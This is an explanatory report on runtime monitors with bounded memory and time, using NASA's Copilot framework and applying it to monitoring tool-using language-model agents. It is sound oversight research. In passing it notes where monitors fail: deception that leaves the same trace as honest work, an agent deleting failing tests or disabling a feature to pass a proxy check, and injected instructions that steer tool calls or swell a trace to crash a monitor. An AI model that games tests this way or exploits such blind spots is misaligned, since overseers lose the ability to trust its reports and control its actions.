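# Runtime monitors with bounded memory and time for autonomous software agents, with the Copilot framework as the worked example

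## What a runtime monitor is and why its memory and time are limited

A runtime monitor is a small program that checks another system's behaviour against a written specification while that system runs. Runtime verification is the discipline of generating such monitors from formal specifications and running them alongside the system. It was developed for software whose failures are dangerous and which has too many possible behaviours to examine beforehand. The standard example is aircraft control. Researchers now also apply it to software agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions by calling tools. Today these agents are usually built on a language model.

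This report's worked example is Copilot, a language and compiler that came out of NASA-funded research and turns specifications into monitors written in C. The Copilot project describes it as a real-time programming language and runtime verification framework. It is unrelated to the GitHub and Microsoft AI assistants of the same name.

A monitor's input is a trace, the sequence of events or sampled values that reach it from one run. The specification is a rule in a language whose meaning is exact enough for a compiler to produce the monitor from it. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. A run may go on indefinitely, but at any moment the monitor has received only its beginning, so the verdict can be satisfied, violated or not yet decided. Take the rule that nothing may write to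 a database before the setup routine has run. The rule is permanently violated if a write comes first and permanently satisfied if setup comes first. Until one of the two happens, the verdict is not yet decided.

Leucker and Schallhart also distinguish online monitoring, which checks a run as it happens, from offline monitoring, which checks a recording. Unlike an offline monitor, an online monitor can help stop a problem during the run, but it also competes with the running system for memory and processor time.

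### What a monitor can observe of a software agent

An agent runs as a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the loop in Codex, the company's coding agent. A program sends a prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list a directory and reporting the output. For a tool call, the program executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a final message. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's documentation page *agent loop* describes the same cycle for Claude Code.

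In this arrangement, the model accesses files and servers only through the program around it, so that program is a natural place for a monitor. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that take user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results as input. The trace excludes the model's internal reasoning, so the monitors' rules neither observe nor constrain it.

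*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes a monitoring architecture for agents that distinguishes events that can be stopped from events that can only be observed. Some software at the edge of the loop, such as a wrapper around a tool, can hold an operation back while the monitors reach a verdict. Other software only provides reports, such as a tool's result, which arrives after the tool has acted, or a status update from a remote agent, which gives no control over that agent. A monitor can use these reports to raise an alarm or start a repair, but it cannot prevent the events they describe.

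The events a monitor receives must also be defined carefully. Ferrando points out that a model's statement that someone approved an action is not evidence of approval. For a coding agent, the event "tests passed" should therefore come from the test runner's exit status, never from the model's own report. Ferrando also distinguishes attempts from completed effects. If a wrapper blocks a message, the agent tried to send it but no message went out, so a rule about messages must specify whether it applies to attempts or to sent messages.

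Four rules for an imagined coding agent will serve as running examples. They are invented for illustration and come from no deployed system.

- Rule A: Deploy only if the tests have passed since the last edit.
- Rule B: Send at most 3 outgoing messages in any 5 consecutive steps.
- Rule C: Never use a credential after it has been revoked.
- Rule D: Every approval request is eventually answered.

A step is one round in which the monitor reads its inputs, evaluates the rules and updates what it has stored. Suppose the agent edits a file, passes the tests, deploys, edits again and deploys again. The first deployment complies with Rule A, but the second breaks it because an edit came after the last passing test. An online monitor can report the violation at that fifth event, or when the agent requests the deployment if a wrapper holds the call. The four rules differ in how demanding they are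 to monitor, even though each fits on one line of English. Rule A depends on the order of a few kinds of event, Rule B on a count over a short window, Rule C on a list of credentials that may keep growing, and Rule D on something that has not happened yet.

### How monitoring differs from testing, proof, logging and a model as judge

A tester runs the system on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with expected ones, whereas a monitor checks whatever run occurs. Leucker and Schallhart therefore describe runtime verification as a form of passive testing, and as "testing forever" when the monitor ships inside the finished product. The drawback is that a monitor finds a fault only when the fault occurs, and by then the system may be in service.

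Static proof covers all of a system's runs before any of them takes place. Model checking, an automatic form of it, checks whether every run of a model of the system satisfies the rule. A monitor checks only one run, which is much easier. For nondeterministic finite automata, a simple standard model of computation, Leucker and Schallhart note that deciding whether an automaton accepts a given word is NLOGSPACE-complete, so working memory need grow only with the logarithm of the input. Deciding whether one automaton's whole language lies inside another's is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient method for such problems.

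Proof is also limited in practice because it usually concerns a model of the system rather than the software itself, so a proved property can still fail in the aircraft if the model is inaccurate. *Copilot 3* (Perez, Dedden and Goodloe, 2020) makes this point and adds that systems that use machine learning are not amenable to formal verification. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, still calls static verification of whole pipelines that contain a large language model impractical. It treats runtime verification as a complement to proof, not a replacement, which seems right because a year without a reported violation doesn't prove that the next run will be correct.

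Logging is the practice most similar to runtime monitoring, and the two were once hardly distinct. According to *Monitoring Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Goodloe and Pike, 2010), "monitor" in early work usually meant collecting a program's trace for engineers to analyse later. A log records events without checking whether they satisfy a rule. It also grows with every event, whereas a monitor needs to keep only as much of the past as its rule requires, which for some rules is very little.

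The newest alternative is a second language model that reads the agent's transcript and judges whether the agent behaved properly. Its instructions are in ordinary language, so its standard has no exact meaning, and it can judge the same transcript differently on two readings. *AgentLTL* (2026) instead scores the trace directly against a specification in temporal logic, a logic for statements about order in time, and the result also shows which layer of the procedure failed. But a language model can judge whether an email is threatening or a summary is misleading, which a monitor of this kind cannot do because the answer depends on what free text means. Kekatos and colleagues place such rules outside the reach of structural monitoring. Rules A to D avoid the problem because each refers to events that ordinary code can recognise.

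### Where Copilot came from

In September 2008 NASA awarded a contract called "Monitor Synthesis for Software Health Management" to the software company Galois and the National Institute of Aerospace, a research institute. Perez and colleagues report that the contract's first product was a survey of the field, which Goodloe and Pike published in 2010.

The survey's case for monitors rests on three failures in aerospace systems. One occurred on a Boeing 777 that left Perth for Kuala Lumpur on 1 August 2005. An accelerometer in its inertial reference unit had failed in June 2001 but kept producing high readings. The maintenance computer recorded the failure, but the flight software did not check that record at startup. When another accelerometer failed during the climb, the software went back to using the broken one. The nose pitched up, the indicated speed fell from 270 to 158 knots and the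 stall warning went off. The crew returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt. The flight software needed to follow a rule, of the same form as Rule C, against using a sensor after that sensor's failure has been recorded.

Certification tests would probably not have exposed that chain of events. More testing could not have shown that such systems are safe enough in general, because the accepted limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per hour of operation, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Goodloe and Pike also considered it impractical to prove a whole industrial design correct at the code level. Monitoring was the remaining option, but they found few suitable tools for it.

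Avionics is a hard real-time domain, meaning that a missed deadline counts as a failure. An engine controller that responds late, for example, may cause the engine to fail. The well-known monitoring frameworks of the time, MaC and MOP, were aimed at Java programs without hard deadlines. RMOR targeted C and ran in constant memory, but it inserted code into the program it monitored. Avionics software is commonly synchronous, meaning that all its parts advance in step with a common clock. The only effort Goodloe and Pike knew of to specify monitors for synchronous systems was LOLA, which became one of the models for Copilot's language.

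Copilot remains a research tool. NASA Langley has used it to monitor drone test flights, but Perez and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody planned to take it through the Federal Aviation Administration's qualification process.

### The four constraints

*Copilot* (Pike, Goodloe and colleagues, 2010) sets four constraints on any monitor for hard real-time systems. *Copilot* (Pike, Wegmann and colleagues, 2011) restates them under the acronym FaCTS, for functionality, certifiability, timing and SWaP (size, weight and power).

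Functionality means the monitor must not change what the observed program does unless that program has violated its specification. This requirement is common to all runtime verification.

Certifiability is more specific to aviation. Airborne software goes through an expensive evaluation under a standard then called DO-178B. Most monitoring frameworks inserted checking code throughout the source of the program they observed, and in certified software each insertion requires a costly new evaluation. Copilot therefore leaves the source code unchanged and samples the program's variables from outside. The 2010 paper does not claim that this removes the need for re-certification, only that it may make the process less onerous.

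The timing constraint is that the monitor must not disrupt the schedule of the program it observes. Engineers check this with a worst-case execution time analysis, which establishes an upper limit on how long a piece of code can take on given hardware. If a monitor looks back over everything it has received, each step takes longer than the one before, so no limit computed before the flight will hold for all of it.

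SWaP (size, weight and power) refers to a system's physical limits, which include memory. Pike and colleagues mention embedded processors with just a few kilobytes available. A monitor that saved one four-byte reading ten times a second would fill four kilobytes in under two minutes.

Copilot's monitors are designed to run in constant time and constant space because of limits on timing and on size, weight and power (SWaP), and the rest of Copilot depends on this decision. Constant space means that the generated C code never requests more memory while it runs. Constant time means that the work in each step stays within a fixed limit, however long the monitor has been running. The time and memory needed to generate the monitor hardly matter, since it is generated once, on the ground.

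The 2010 survey had a slightly different list, with reliability where the Copilot papers have SWaP. It required the system with its monitor to be at least as reliable as the system without it. Goodloe and Pike worried about a "babbling monitor" that signals errors continuously when nothing is wrong. Under their condition, faults in the monitor may even spread to the observed system, provided that the failures the monitor prevents outweigh the failures it adds.

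### Which constraints still hold for an agent on a server

Much of the physical reason for limiting a monitor's memory and time does not apply on a server. A million events of one kilobyte each occupy about a gigabyte, which a server can hold, and a monitor's weight does not matter in a data centre. A coding agent rarely has deadlines as tight as an engine controller's, and it does not need airworthiness approval. These differences are a reasonable argument for letting an agent's monitor keep the whole trace and search it at every call.

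Keeping the full history is probably fine for short sessions, but searching it delays long ones. A monitor that must clear each tool call before its release adds its own running time to every call. If it searches the full history, it does ten thousand times as much work at the ten-thousandth call as at the first. Ferrando's architecture gives each monitor a deadline for its verdict. When a required verdict comes too late, the operator's settings determine whether the system lets the operation through without a usable verdict (fail-open) or blocks it where it can (fail-closed). Predictable delay therefore matters for software agents, though for a different reason than in an aircraft.

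The operator faces the same choice if the monitor crashes. A monitor can crash by running out of memory, and an outsider may be able to cause this. Kekatos and colleagues describe how an instruction planted in an email or a web page can steer an agent's tool calls, and such an instruction could presumably also make the trace very long. A monitor with fixed storage cannot run out of memory through its own growth, but it can still crash in other ways, for instance by dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array.

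Certifiability still matters for software agents, but in a weaker form. No authority has to re-evaluate the agent, but somebody has to trust the monitor, and Ferrando's guarantees depend on the explicit assumption that the monitoring code and the wrappers around the tools are correct. One person can audit a few hundred lines of C with no memory allocation and no unbounded loops. Because this code is outside the model, replacing the model does not by itself require a new audit, as long as the tools and the format of their events stay the same.

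## Which rules a monitor can decide from a run in progress

Even a monitor audited line by line can check only the part of a run that has happened so far. Some rules can never be decided from that part, however long it is. More memory would not help, because the missing information lies in the future or in other runs.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a rule for which every infinite run that breaks it has a finite beginning that already breaks it, however the run continues. Rules A, B and C are all safety properties. If the agent deploys after an untested edit, it has broken Rule A, and passing the tests a minute later does not undo that. Likewise, nothing the agent does later can undo a fourth message within five steps, which breaks Rule B, or the use of a revoked credential, which breaks Rule C.

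*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) pairs this definition with its counterpart, co-safety. A rule is a co-safety property if every run that satisfies it has a finite beginning that guarantees the rule is satisfied, whatever happens next. "The agent eventually files its report" is a co-safety property because once the agent files the report, no later event can violate the rule.

A liveness property is a rule that no finite run can violate, because every finite run has a continuation that satisfies it. Rule D, that every approval request is eventually answered, is a liveness property. A request that has waited a thousand steps may still be answered at the next step, so a monitor can never report Rule D as violated. It can never report Rule D as satisfied either, because the agent may always make another request that nobody answers.

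The usual fix is to add a deadline, which somebody has to choose. "Every approval request is answered within 20 steps" is a safety property, so a monitor can report a violation when the twentieth step passes without an answer. Adding the deadline changes the rule, because an answer at the twenty-first step satisfies the original rule but violates the new one.

Most agent sessions end, which allows another repair. If the program around the model emits an event when a session closes, a monitor can check that no session closes with a request still open. But for an agent that runs for weeks, that verdict may come too late to be useful.

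| Rule | Can a monitor report a violation? | Can it report final satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules A, B and C | Yes, at the step that breaks the rule | No, a later step may still break it |
| Rule D as written | No | No |
| Rule D with a deadline of 20 steps | Yes, when the deadline passes | No, a later request may go unanswered |
| "The agent eventually files its report" | No | Yes, once the agent files it |

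### Three verdicts for temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the standard language for rules of this sort. It adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". G p means that p holds at every step from now on, F p means that p holds now or at some later step, and X p means that p holds at the next step. The formula p U q means that q holds now or at some later step and that p holds at every step before that. Rule D becomes G (request → F answer).

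LTL formulas are true or false of infinite runs, but a monitor sees only the finite beginning of a run. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three truth values. A formula is true of a finite beginning if every infinite continuation satisfies it, false if no continuation does, and inconclusive otherwise. They argue that two values would mislead, because the monitor would have to report "true" or "false" even when the run could still satisfy or violate the formula.

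They convert the formula into a finite-state machine with three outputs. The machine reads one event at a time and outputs "true" or "false" as soon as the answer is certain. After that, the output never changes. One bad deployment therefore makes the verdict on Rule A "false" for the rest of the run, and the machine doesn't signal later ones. An operator who wants an alert for each bad deployment has to either restart the monitor or evaluate the condition afresh at every step.

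Some monitors report failures later than this machine does. The formula G (p ∨ X false) requires p at every step except where the next step is impossible. A next step always comes, so the formula means the same as G p, and the machine outputs "false" as soon as p fails. The slower monitors work through the formula piece by piece and report the failure one step later. Bauer and colleagues show that if X false is replaced with F false, those monitors never report the failure, although the formula still means G p.

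### Monitorability

The machine may contain a state that outputs "inconclusive" and has no path to either of the other outputs. Bauer and colleagues call the beginning of a run an ugly prefix if it leads to such a state. A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, so at every point of every run, some continuation leads to a verdict. They take the idea from Pnueli and Zaks, who introduced it in 2006 for PSL, a specification language used in hardware design.

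G p is monitorable. If p means "the agent does not access the production database", then whatever has happened in the run so far, a single access to the database is enough to show that G p is false.

GF p, which requires p to hold infinitely often, is not monitorable. Suppose p means "the agent saves its work". After any finite run, the agent might keep saving forever, which would satisfy the formula, or never save again, which would violate it. A monitor can therefore never determine from a finite run whether the formula holds. Rule D is not monitorable for the same reason.

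When a rule is undecided, later steps may still settle the verdict. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives the example of p U q after a run in which only p has held. The verdict is open, but a step with q would make it "true" and a step with neither p nor q would make it "false".

Unmonitorable rules are common. Bauer and colleagues ran their generator on 97 LTL formulas from a public collection of specifications written for real systems. For 43 of them (44 per cent), the monitor was a single state that output "inconclusive" forever. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) cites this figure in arguing for a "robust" semantics under which more formulas can be monitored. I would not read it as an estimate for agent rules, since the formulas came from system design and nobody chose them with monitoring in mind. But it suggests that a team writing temporal rules for an agent should expect some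 to be useless at runtime. The generator exposes these rules before deployment. Deciding monitorability is PSPACE-hard in general, as Bollig notes, but the other 54 formulas gave monitors with about as many states as the formula had symbols.

Researchers disagree about whether this is the right definition. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the dispute with the rule "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached". Pnueli and Zaks's definition counts this rule as monitorable, because a failure at any moment would show that the rule had been broken. But a run in which neither failure nor success ever occurs also breaks the rule, and no monitor can report that. An agent under the rule "never delete customer data, and eventually finish the migration" could stall forever without setting off an alarm. Several other definitions exclude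 such rules and accept only safety properties, or only some of them.

Aceto and colleagues rank rules by what a monitor can guarantee. The weakest useful guarantee is a correct verdict on at least one run. A stronger one is that a verdict stays reachable throughout, and a still stronger one is that the monitor catches every violation, or else every satisfaction. Almost no rule lets a monitor catch every violation and every satisfaction. If a run may stop at any time, it may stop before its first event, so such a monitor must have a verdict for the empty run. Verdicts are irrevocable, so that verdict also applies to every other run, which is correct only for rules that always hold or never hold.

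*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) discusses a looser standard, weak monitorability, which it defines as having at least one prefix that is not ugly. The formula X p ∨ GF p meets this standard. If p holds at the second step, the formula is true whatever happens later. If not, the monitor will never reach a verdict.

An operator who treats a monitor's silence as a sign of compliance needs a guarantee that every violation gets reported, and only safety properties provide it. Bauer and colleagues argue against the belief that monitoring suits only safety properties, and under their definition they are right. But they also point out that a verdict that stays "inconclusive" forever implies compliance only when the rule is a safety property. For other monitorable rules, the run may still be a violation. Pnueli and Zaks's condition is therefore a reasonable test of whether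 a monitor is worth running, but a poor test of whether its silence indicates compliance.

### Rules about the past and rules with a deadline

Safety properties still differ in when a monitor can reach a verdict. Formulas in past-time temporal logic refer only to the present and the past, and Copilot supports this logic with four operators. As Perez and colleagues define them, `previous` gives a condition's value one step ago, `alwaysBeen` is true if the condition has held at every step so far, `eventuallyPrev` is true if it has ever held, and `since` is true if one condition has held continuously since another became true.

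Rule A fits this logic well. It requires that, if the agent deploys now, no edit has happened since the tests last passed. Everything the monitor needs to check has happened by the time the agent requests the deployment, so the monitor decides in the same step, and a wrapper can hold the call until it does. Rule B also depends only on steps up to the present, although it mentions a window. If the agent sends messages at steps 1, 2 and 4, a message at step 5 breaks the rule immediately. Rule C needs only the record of past revocations.

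Suppose the rule is "an alarm is acknowledged within 5 steps" and an alarm goes off at step 10. If somebody acknowledges it at step 12, the monitor can mark that alarm as dealt with then. If nobody does, the monitor cannot decide until step 15, when it reports a violation. By then there is no action to block, because the rule was broken by an omission and the alarm itself was legitimate.

The delay does more harm when the first event is risky. Under the rule "every deployment is followed by a health check within 5 steps", a bad deployment has been live for five steps before the monitor reports the missing check. A wrapper cannot hold the deployment until the verdict arrives, because the health check can only happen after the deployment. The rule's author can get an immediate verdict by changing the requirement, for example to "deploy only if the previous deployment has had its health check".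 This rule still allows the first unchecked deployment, but the wrapper can block the next one.

Copilot also has bounded-future operators. `eventually 5` applied to a condition means that the condition holds at some point from now until 5 samples from now. A monitor cannot read a sensor value that does not exist yet, and Copilot's compiler rejects specifications that require one. The specification's author has to delay the input stream by putting extra samples at the front, so the monitor's result always applies to a moment a few steps earlier.

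Perez and colleagues give the example of a safety system that must engage within 5 steps of a battery voltage going too high. They mention adding samples to the signal that shows whether the safety system is engaged, which delays that signal, but they don't mention that the voltage condition needs the same delay. Without it, the monitor would compare the current voltage with the state of the safety system several steps earlier and raise a false alarm as soon as the voltage first went too high.

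Rewriting the rule in past-time logic does not remove the wait. The past-time version, "No alarm from 5 steps ago has gone unacknowledged ever since," gives the same result at the same step as the original.

Counting steps also differs from measuring time. Bauer and colleagues observe that people who write XXX a, "a holds three steps from now", usually mean three units of time, however many other events come in between. They extend their three verdicts and their method of generating monitors to TLTL, a timed logic that Raskin introduced in 1999 and that can express this meaning. Some monitors take a step only when an event arrives. If the agent goes silent after an alarm, such a monitor never reaches the fifth step and never reports the violation. To detect the missed deadline, it must also receive clock ticks as events.

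### Rules that no single run can settle

Suppose an agent reads a confidential salary file and then writes a public job advertisement offering "competitive pay". A monitor that sees only this run cannot decide whether the file influenced the wording, because that depends on what the agent would have written if the file had held other figures.

The rule here is non-interference, which requires that secret inputs not affect public outputs. It is a hyperproperty, a condition on a set of runs taken together, whereas every rule discussed so far is a condition on one run at a time. One run is never enough to refute it, but for a deterministic system two runs are enough if they have the same public inputs, different secrets and different public outputs.

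Bollig analyses a related requirement called opacity, under which an observer must never be able to conclude that a secret event has happened. In his example, the system emits p at every step, and a secret event may occur unseen alongside one of them. The observer sees p, p, p in either case and cannot tell whether the secret event happened. If the system is changed so that the secret event always occurs at the first step, the observer still sees p, p, p, but anyone who knows how the system works can infer the secret. The observed run is the same, and only the set of other possible runs has changed. A program can check opacity in advance if it has a finite model of the system, although the problem is PSPACE-complete. Nobody has a usable model of that kind for an agent built on a large language model.

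One approximation is to compare several runs. Bollig points to monitoring techniques for HyperLTL, an extension of LTL whose formulas relate several traces. For an agent, the operator could repeat a task with a different secret and compare the outputs. But language models usually produce varying text even from identical inputs, so a difference between two runs proves little without many repetitions. The repeated runs also need simulated tools so that the agent doesn't repeat real actions, such as sending emails.

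The more common approximation tracks the flow of labelled data within a single run. The software labels data from secret sources, copies the label to everything computed from that data, and reports a violation when labelled data reaches a public output. The rule that labelled data must not reach a public output is a safety property, so an ordinary monitor can check it at each output.

Label tracking can mark values that reveal nothing and can also miss real leaks. For example, a salary multiplied by zero can still carry the label, though the result reveals nothing about the salary. Language models make this much worse, because everything in the prompt may influence everything the model writes. A conservative tracker therefore has to label all the text the agent writes after reading labeled data, including messages unrelated to that data.

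A tracker that follows only copied strings avoids those reports but misses paraphrases and translations. It also misses secrets that leak through what an agent chooses to do. If an agent sends "hello" only when a salary exceeds 100,000, the message contains no labelled text but still reveals that the salary is above that amount.

For agents, the cautious version is close to a much simpler rule that forbids sending anything outside the company after reading the salary file. This is a past-time rule, and a monitor can decide it immediately. It also forbids a lot of harmless work, which may be acceptable for a salary file but would be unworkable for an agent whose whole job is answering customers from confidential records.

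### Goals that are not rules about a trace

Most of what people want from an agent, such as being helpful and not deceiving them, is nothing like Rules A to D. A sceptic can fairly object that these monitors check the easy requirements instead of the important ones.

The objection is correct about the goals themselves. Whether a statement deceives depends on what the speaker takes to be true and what the listener comes to believe, and the monitor's trace records neither. Bollig's examples of unobservable faults show when this missing information matters. In one system, a visible signal appears two steps after every hidden error, so a monitor can infer the error from the signal. In another, runs with and without the error look identical from outside, so no monitor can tell them apart. Similarly, a monitor cannot detect a deception that leaves the same recorded events as an honest run.

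Other deceptions do leave evidence, so a monitor can check a proxy rule such as "never report the tests as passed unless the test runner has exited successfully since the last edit". If the agent reports through a tool with a status field, both the claim and the test result are events that ordinary code can recognise. The monitor then catches every false claim of this kind at the moment the agent makes it. Free text would first have to be turned into such events, which is harder.

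But an agent that deleted the failing tests before running the rest complies with this rule. So does one that truthfully reports passing tests but doesn't mention that it disabled a feature to make them pass. The proxy also catches honest mistakes, such as misreading a truncated test log. A violation therefore shows that the record didn't support the claim, but not whether the agent intended to deceive.

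Helpfulness is harder to monitor. A monitor can check that the agent sends a final message within 50 tool calls of each user request. This check catches an agent stuck in a loop, but it passes one that immediately replies "Done" without doing any work. Prohibitions seem easier to approximate with checkable rules than standards of quality, because a prohibition can often be narrowed to particular acts that appear in the trace, while good work can rarely be identified from a few events.

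The operator should name such a rule after what it checks. "Test claims match test runs" is an accurate label for the example above. If a dashboard labels the same check "honesty", people will rely on it for things the monitor never examined.

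## Which rules can be checked in a fixed amount of memory

Rules A, B and C are all safety properties, but they need very different amounts of memory. Being a safety property does not limit how much memory a rule needs. Roşu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, shows that monitoring a safety property can be as hard as deciding whether a number belongs to an arbitrary set of numbers. For example, a rule might let an agent log out only if the number of tool calls it has made belongs to a certain set. This is a safety property because nothing the agent does later can undo a forbidden logout. But at the logout the monitor must determine whether the number is in the set, and for some sets no program can do that.

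### Histories that the future cannot tell apart

A monitor only needs to store the part of the past that can affect later verdicts. Two histories are equivalent if the rule gives the same verdicts after both, whatever events come next. If there are finitely many kinds of event, a monitor with fixed memory can check the rule exactly when the possible histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes. This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem from automata theory, applied to monitors.

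If there are finitely many classes, the monitor can store which class the current history belongs to. It can work out the next class from the current class and the new event, because equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same event extends both. If there are more classes than the memory has states, two histories from different classes must leave the memory in the same state. The rule requires different verdicts when some continuation follows each of these histories, but the monitor gives the same verdicts, so it is wrong about at least one.

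*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) defines a monitor as an equivalence relation on histories, with an output for each class. The monitor is finite-state, and so needs only a fixed amount of memory, when the relation has finitely many classes.

Roşu's example of a one-time access key shows how to count classes. A client may activate the key, use it at most once and then close it. The histories "activate, close" and "activate, use, close" belong to the same class because any further event after either one breaks the rule. The rule has five classes: nothing yet, activated, used, closed and violated. Roşu then relaxes the rule to allow any number of uses between activation and closing. The relaxed rule permits infinitely many histories but has only four classes, because using the key no longer changes what may follow.

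Recording which of N classes applies takes log₂ N bits, rounded up, so even a large number of classes can need little memory. For example, a rule that every 1,000th tool call must be a backup has 1,000 classes, one for each position in the cycle, and recording the current one takes 10 bits.

Every monitorable formula of linear temporal logic can be checked in a fixed amount of memory. Such formulas can be translated into Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read infinite runs. According to *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (2015), a monitorable rule given by a Büchi automaton with n states has a monitor with at most 2ⁿ states, so its current state fits in n bits. The automaton may be exponentially larger than the formula, but formulas about the past avoid this growth.

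### One stored bit per temporal operator

Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (2002), give a method that turns any formula of past-time temporal logic into a small program. They developed it at NASA's Ames Research Center for PathExplorer, a tool that checks running programs. The method works because the program can compute each past-time operator from the present step and the operator's value one step earlier. For example, "p since q" is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and "p since q" was true one step earlier.

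The program in effect fills in a table with a row for each event and a column for each subformula, which is any part of the formula that is itself a formula. Filling in a row requires only the row above it, so the program keeps two rows and discards the rest. Within a row, it evaluates the innermost subformulas first because the values of the larger ones depend on them.

Havelund and Roşu work through the formula "whenever p becomes true, q has been true in the past, and since then r-or-s has not ended". It has nine subformulas, so storing their values for the current and previous events takes 18 bits. But computing the next values requires only three of the nine old ones, one for each temporal operator ("becomes true", "has ended" and the interval that starts with q). The optimised program therefore carries three bits from one event to the next. The work for each event depends on the length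 of the formula and does not grow as more events arrive.

Rule A, which allows deployment only if the tests have passed since the last edit, needs one bit. Call it ok:

ok now = no edit now, and (tests passed now or ok before)

The bit starts as false, and the monitor reports a violation whenever the agent deploys while ok is false. This is what Havelund and Roşu call the strong interval operator, with a passing test opening the interval and an edit closing it. Here is the recurrence on a run of eight steps:

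| Step | Event | ok before | ok now | Verdict on the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit | false | false | |
| 2 | Tests pass | false | true | |
| 3 | Read a file | true | true | |
| 4 | Deploy | true | true | Complies |
| 5 | Edit | true | false | |
| 6 | Deploy | false | false | Violation |
| 7 | Tests pass | false | true | |
| 8 | Deploy | true | true | Complies |

This version checks each deployment afresh. A monitor whose "violated" verdict is permanent needs a third class and therefore a second bit.

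The starting value determines how the monitor treats code that already exists when a session begins. Starting from false treats that code as untested, which causes a false alarm if somebody ran the tests just before the session. Starting from true gives Havelund and Roşu's weak interval operator, which also holds if no edit has ever happened. The monitor would then miss a violation if the agent deployed untested code as its first action. False is the better choice here because a false alarm can be resolved by running the tests once.

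If an edit and a passing test arrive in the same step, the recurrence sets `ok` to false. This is the cautious choice because the monitor doesn't record which came first.

The recurrence also exposes a gap in the rule itself. Suppose the tests start, the agent edits a file while they run, and then they pass. The tests have passed since the last edit, so Rule A permits deployment, although the tests may have run on the old code. A second bit closes the gap, provided that only one test run is in progress at a time:

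clean now = no edit now, and (tests started now or clean before)

ok now = no edit now, and ((tests passed now and clean now) or ok before)

A passing test now counts only if no edit has happened since that test run started. This condition adds one temporal operator to the rule and one bit to the monitor's memory.

The same recurrence covers many familiar rules. Roşu mentions the rule that a system accepts a user's commands only if the user has logged in and has not logged out since. Here the login corresponds to the passing test and the logout to the edit.

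No method can use less than one bit per temporal operator for every specification. Suppose an agent works on ten separate repositories and a specification applies Rule A to each. Each repository may or may not be ready to deploy, independently of the others, so there are 2¹⁰ possible combinations. Any two combinations differ on at least one repository, and deploying to that repository would violate Rule A in one case but not in the other. The monitor therefore has to distinguish all 2¹⁰ combinations, which takes ten bits.

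### Windows of steps and windows of seconds

Rule B allows at most 3 outgoing messages in any 5 consecutive steps. If each step contains at most one message, the monitor can store one bit for each of the previous four steps, add them to the current step's bit, and report a violation when the sum exceeds 3. It can discard older bits because neither the current window nor any later one includes those steps.

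Four bits can take 16 values, but the monitor does not need to distinguish all of them. For example, if the last two steps were silent, earlier messages cannot contribute to a violation, because a window that contains both silent steps holds at most three messages. A check of all 16 values leaves 11 classes that the monitor must distinguish. This still takes four bits, so the simple method already uses as few bits as possible.

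In general, a window of w steps requires at most w − 1 stored values. Copilot keeps these values in arrays whose length its compiler calculates in advance. When the rule only limits a count, the monitor can often use less memory. For "at most 3 messages in any 10,000 steps", it can store how long ago each of the last three messages was sent. A new message breaks the rule if the oldest of the three is still inside the window. Three ages of 14 bits each take 42 bits, compared with 9,999 bits for a full record of the window.

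The number of samples needed to span a time window depends on how often the monitor samples. Pike and colleagues give the rule that an engine must shut off immediately if its temperature rises more than 2.3 degrees within 0.2 seconds. Their monitor samples the temperature every 0.1 seconds, so the specification compares readings two samples apart. If an engineer doubled the sampling rate without editing the specification, the monitor would compare readings only 0.1 seconds apart and could miss a rise that takes the full 0.2 seconds to exceed 2.3 degrees.

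The problem is worse for software agents because their events arrive irregularly. To check the rule "never email the same address twice within 10 minutes", the monitor has to store every address the agent has emailed in the last 10 minutes. If the agent can send at most two emails a second, an array of 1,200 addresses is long enough. Without a limit on the rate, any array can overflow. If a new address then overwrites one from the last 10 minutes, the monitor will miss a second email to the overwritten address.

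The operator can enforce a rate limit by having the wrapper around the email tool delay calls that come too fast. Some rules can be checked in fixed memory without a rate limit. For "At most 3 messages in any 10 minutes", the monitor stores only the times of the last three messages, however many other events occur. For "Export data only if the user consented within the last 24 hours", it stores only the time of the latest consent.

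### Counts without a limit

Some verdicts depend on a number that can grow without limit. For example, an operator might want to know the longest anyone has taken to answer one of the agent's approval requests. In *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*, Henzinger and Saraç (2021) study such verdicts using a server that handles one request at a time, and they measure response time in events. Since the maximum can be any whole number, the histories fall into infinitely many classes. A machine with k states can count only up to some limit no greater than k, and it underestimates any maximum above that limit. Adding a state raises the limit by one event.

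This hardly matters in practice, because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states. A 64-bit counter that goes up a million times a second takes more than 500,000 years to overflow, so for most purposes a monitor with a few such counters has fixed memory, even though it fails the finite-classes test.

Henzinger and Saraç also ask how many counters a monitor needs if each one can hold any whole number. Two are enough for the maximum response time, one for the current wait and one for the longest wait so far. The average takes three counters and the ability to divide. Tracking the exact maximum for each of two request types takes four counters, and they show that three are not enough. A monitor with three can still track one type exactly, but its figure for the other may be too low because it uses its single spare counter for the preferred type when requests of both types are waiting.

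An underestimate can cause the monitor to miss a violation. If a rule forbids waits longer than 500 events and the monitor can count only to 255, it never reports a violation. But a rule with a stated threshold does not require unlimited counting. A request that has waited 21 steps and one that has waited 2,000 both violate the rule "every approval request is answered within 20 steps", so the count can stop at 21.

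### Why Rule C has no fixed bound

Rule C forbids using a credential after it has been revoked. A monitor for one credential needs a single bit to record whether that credential has been revoked. The difficulty comes from the number of credentials.

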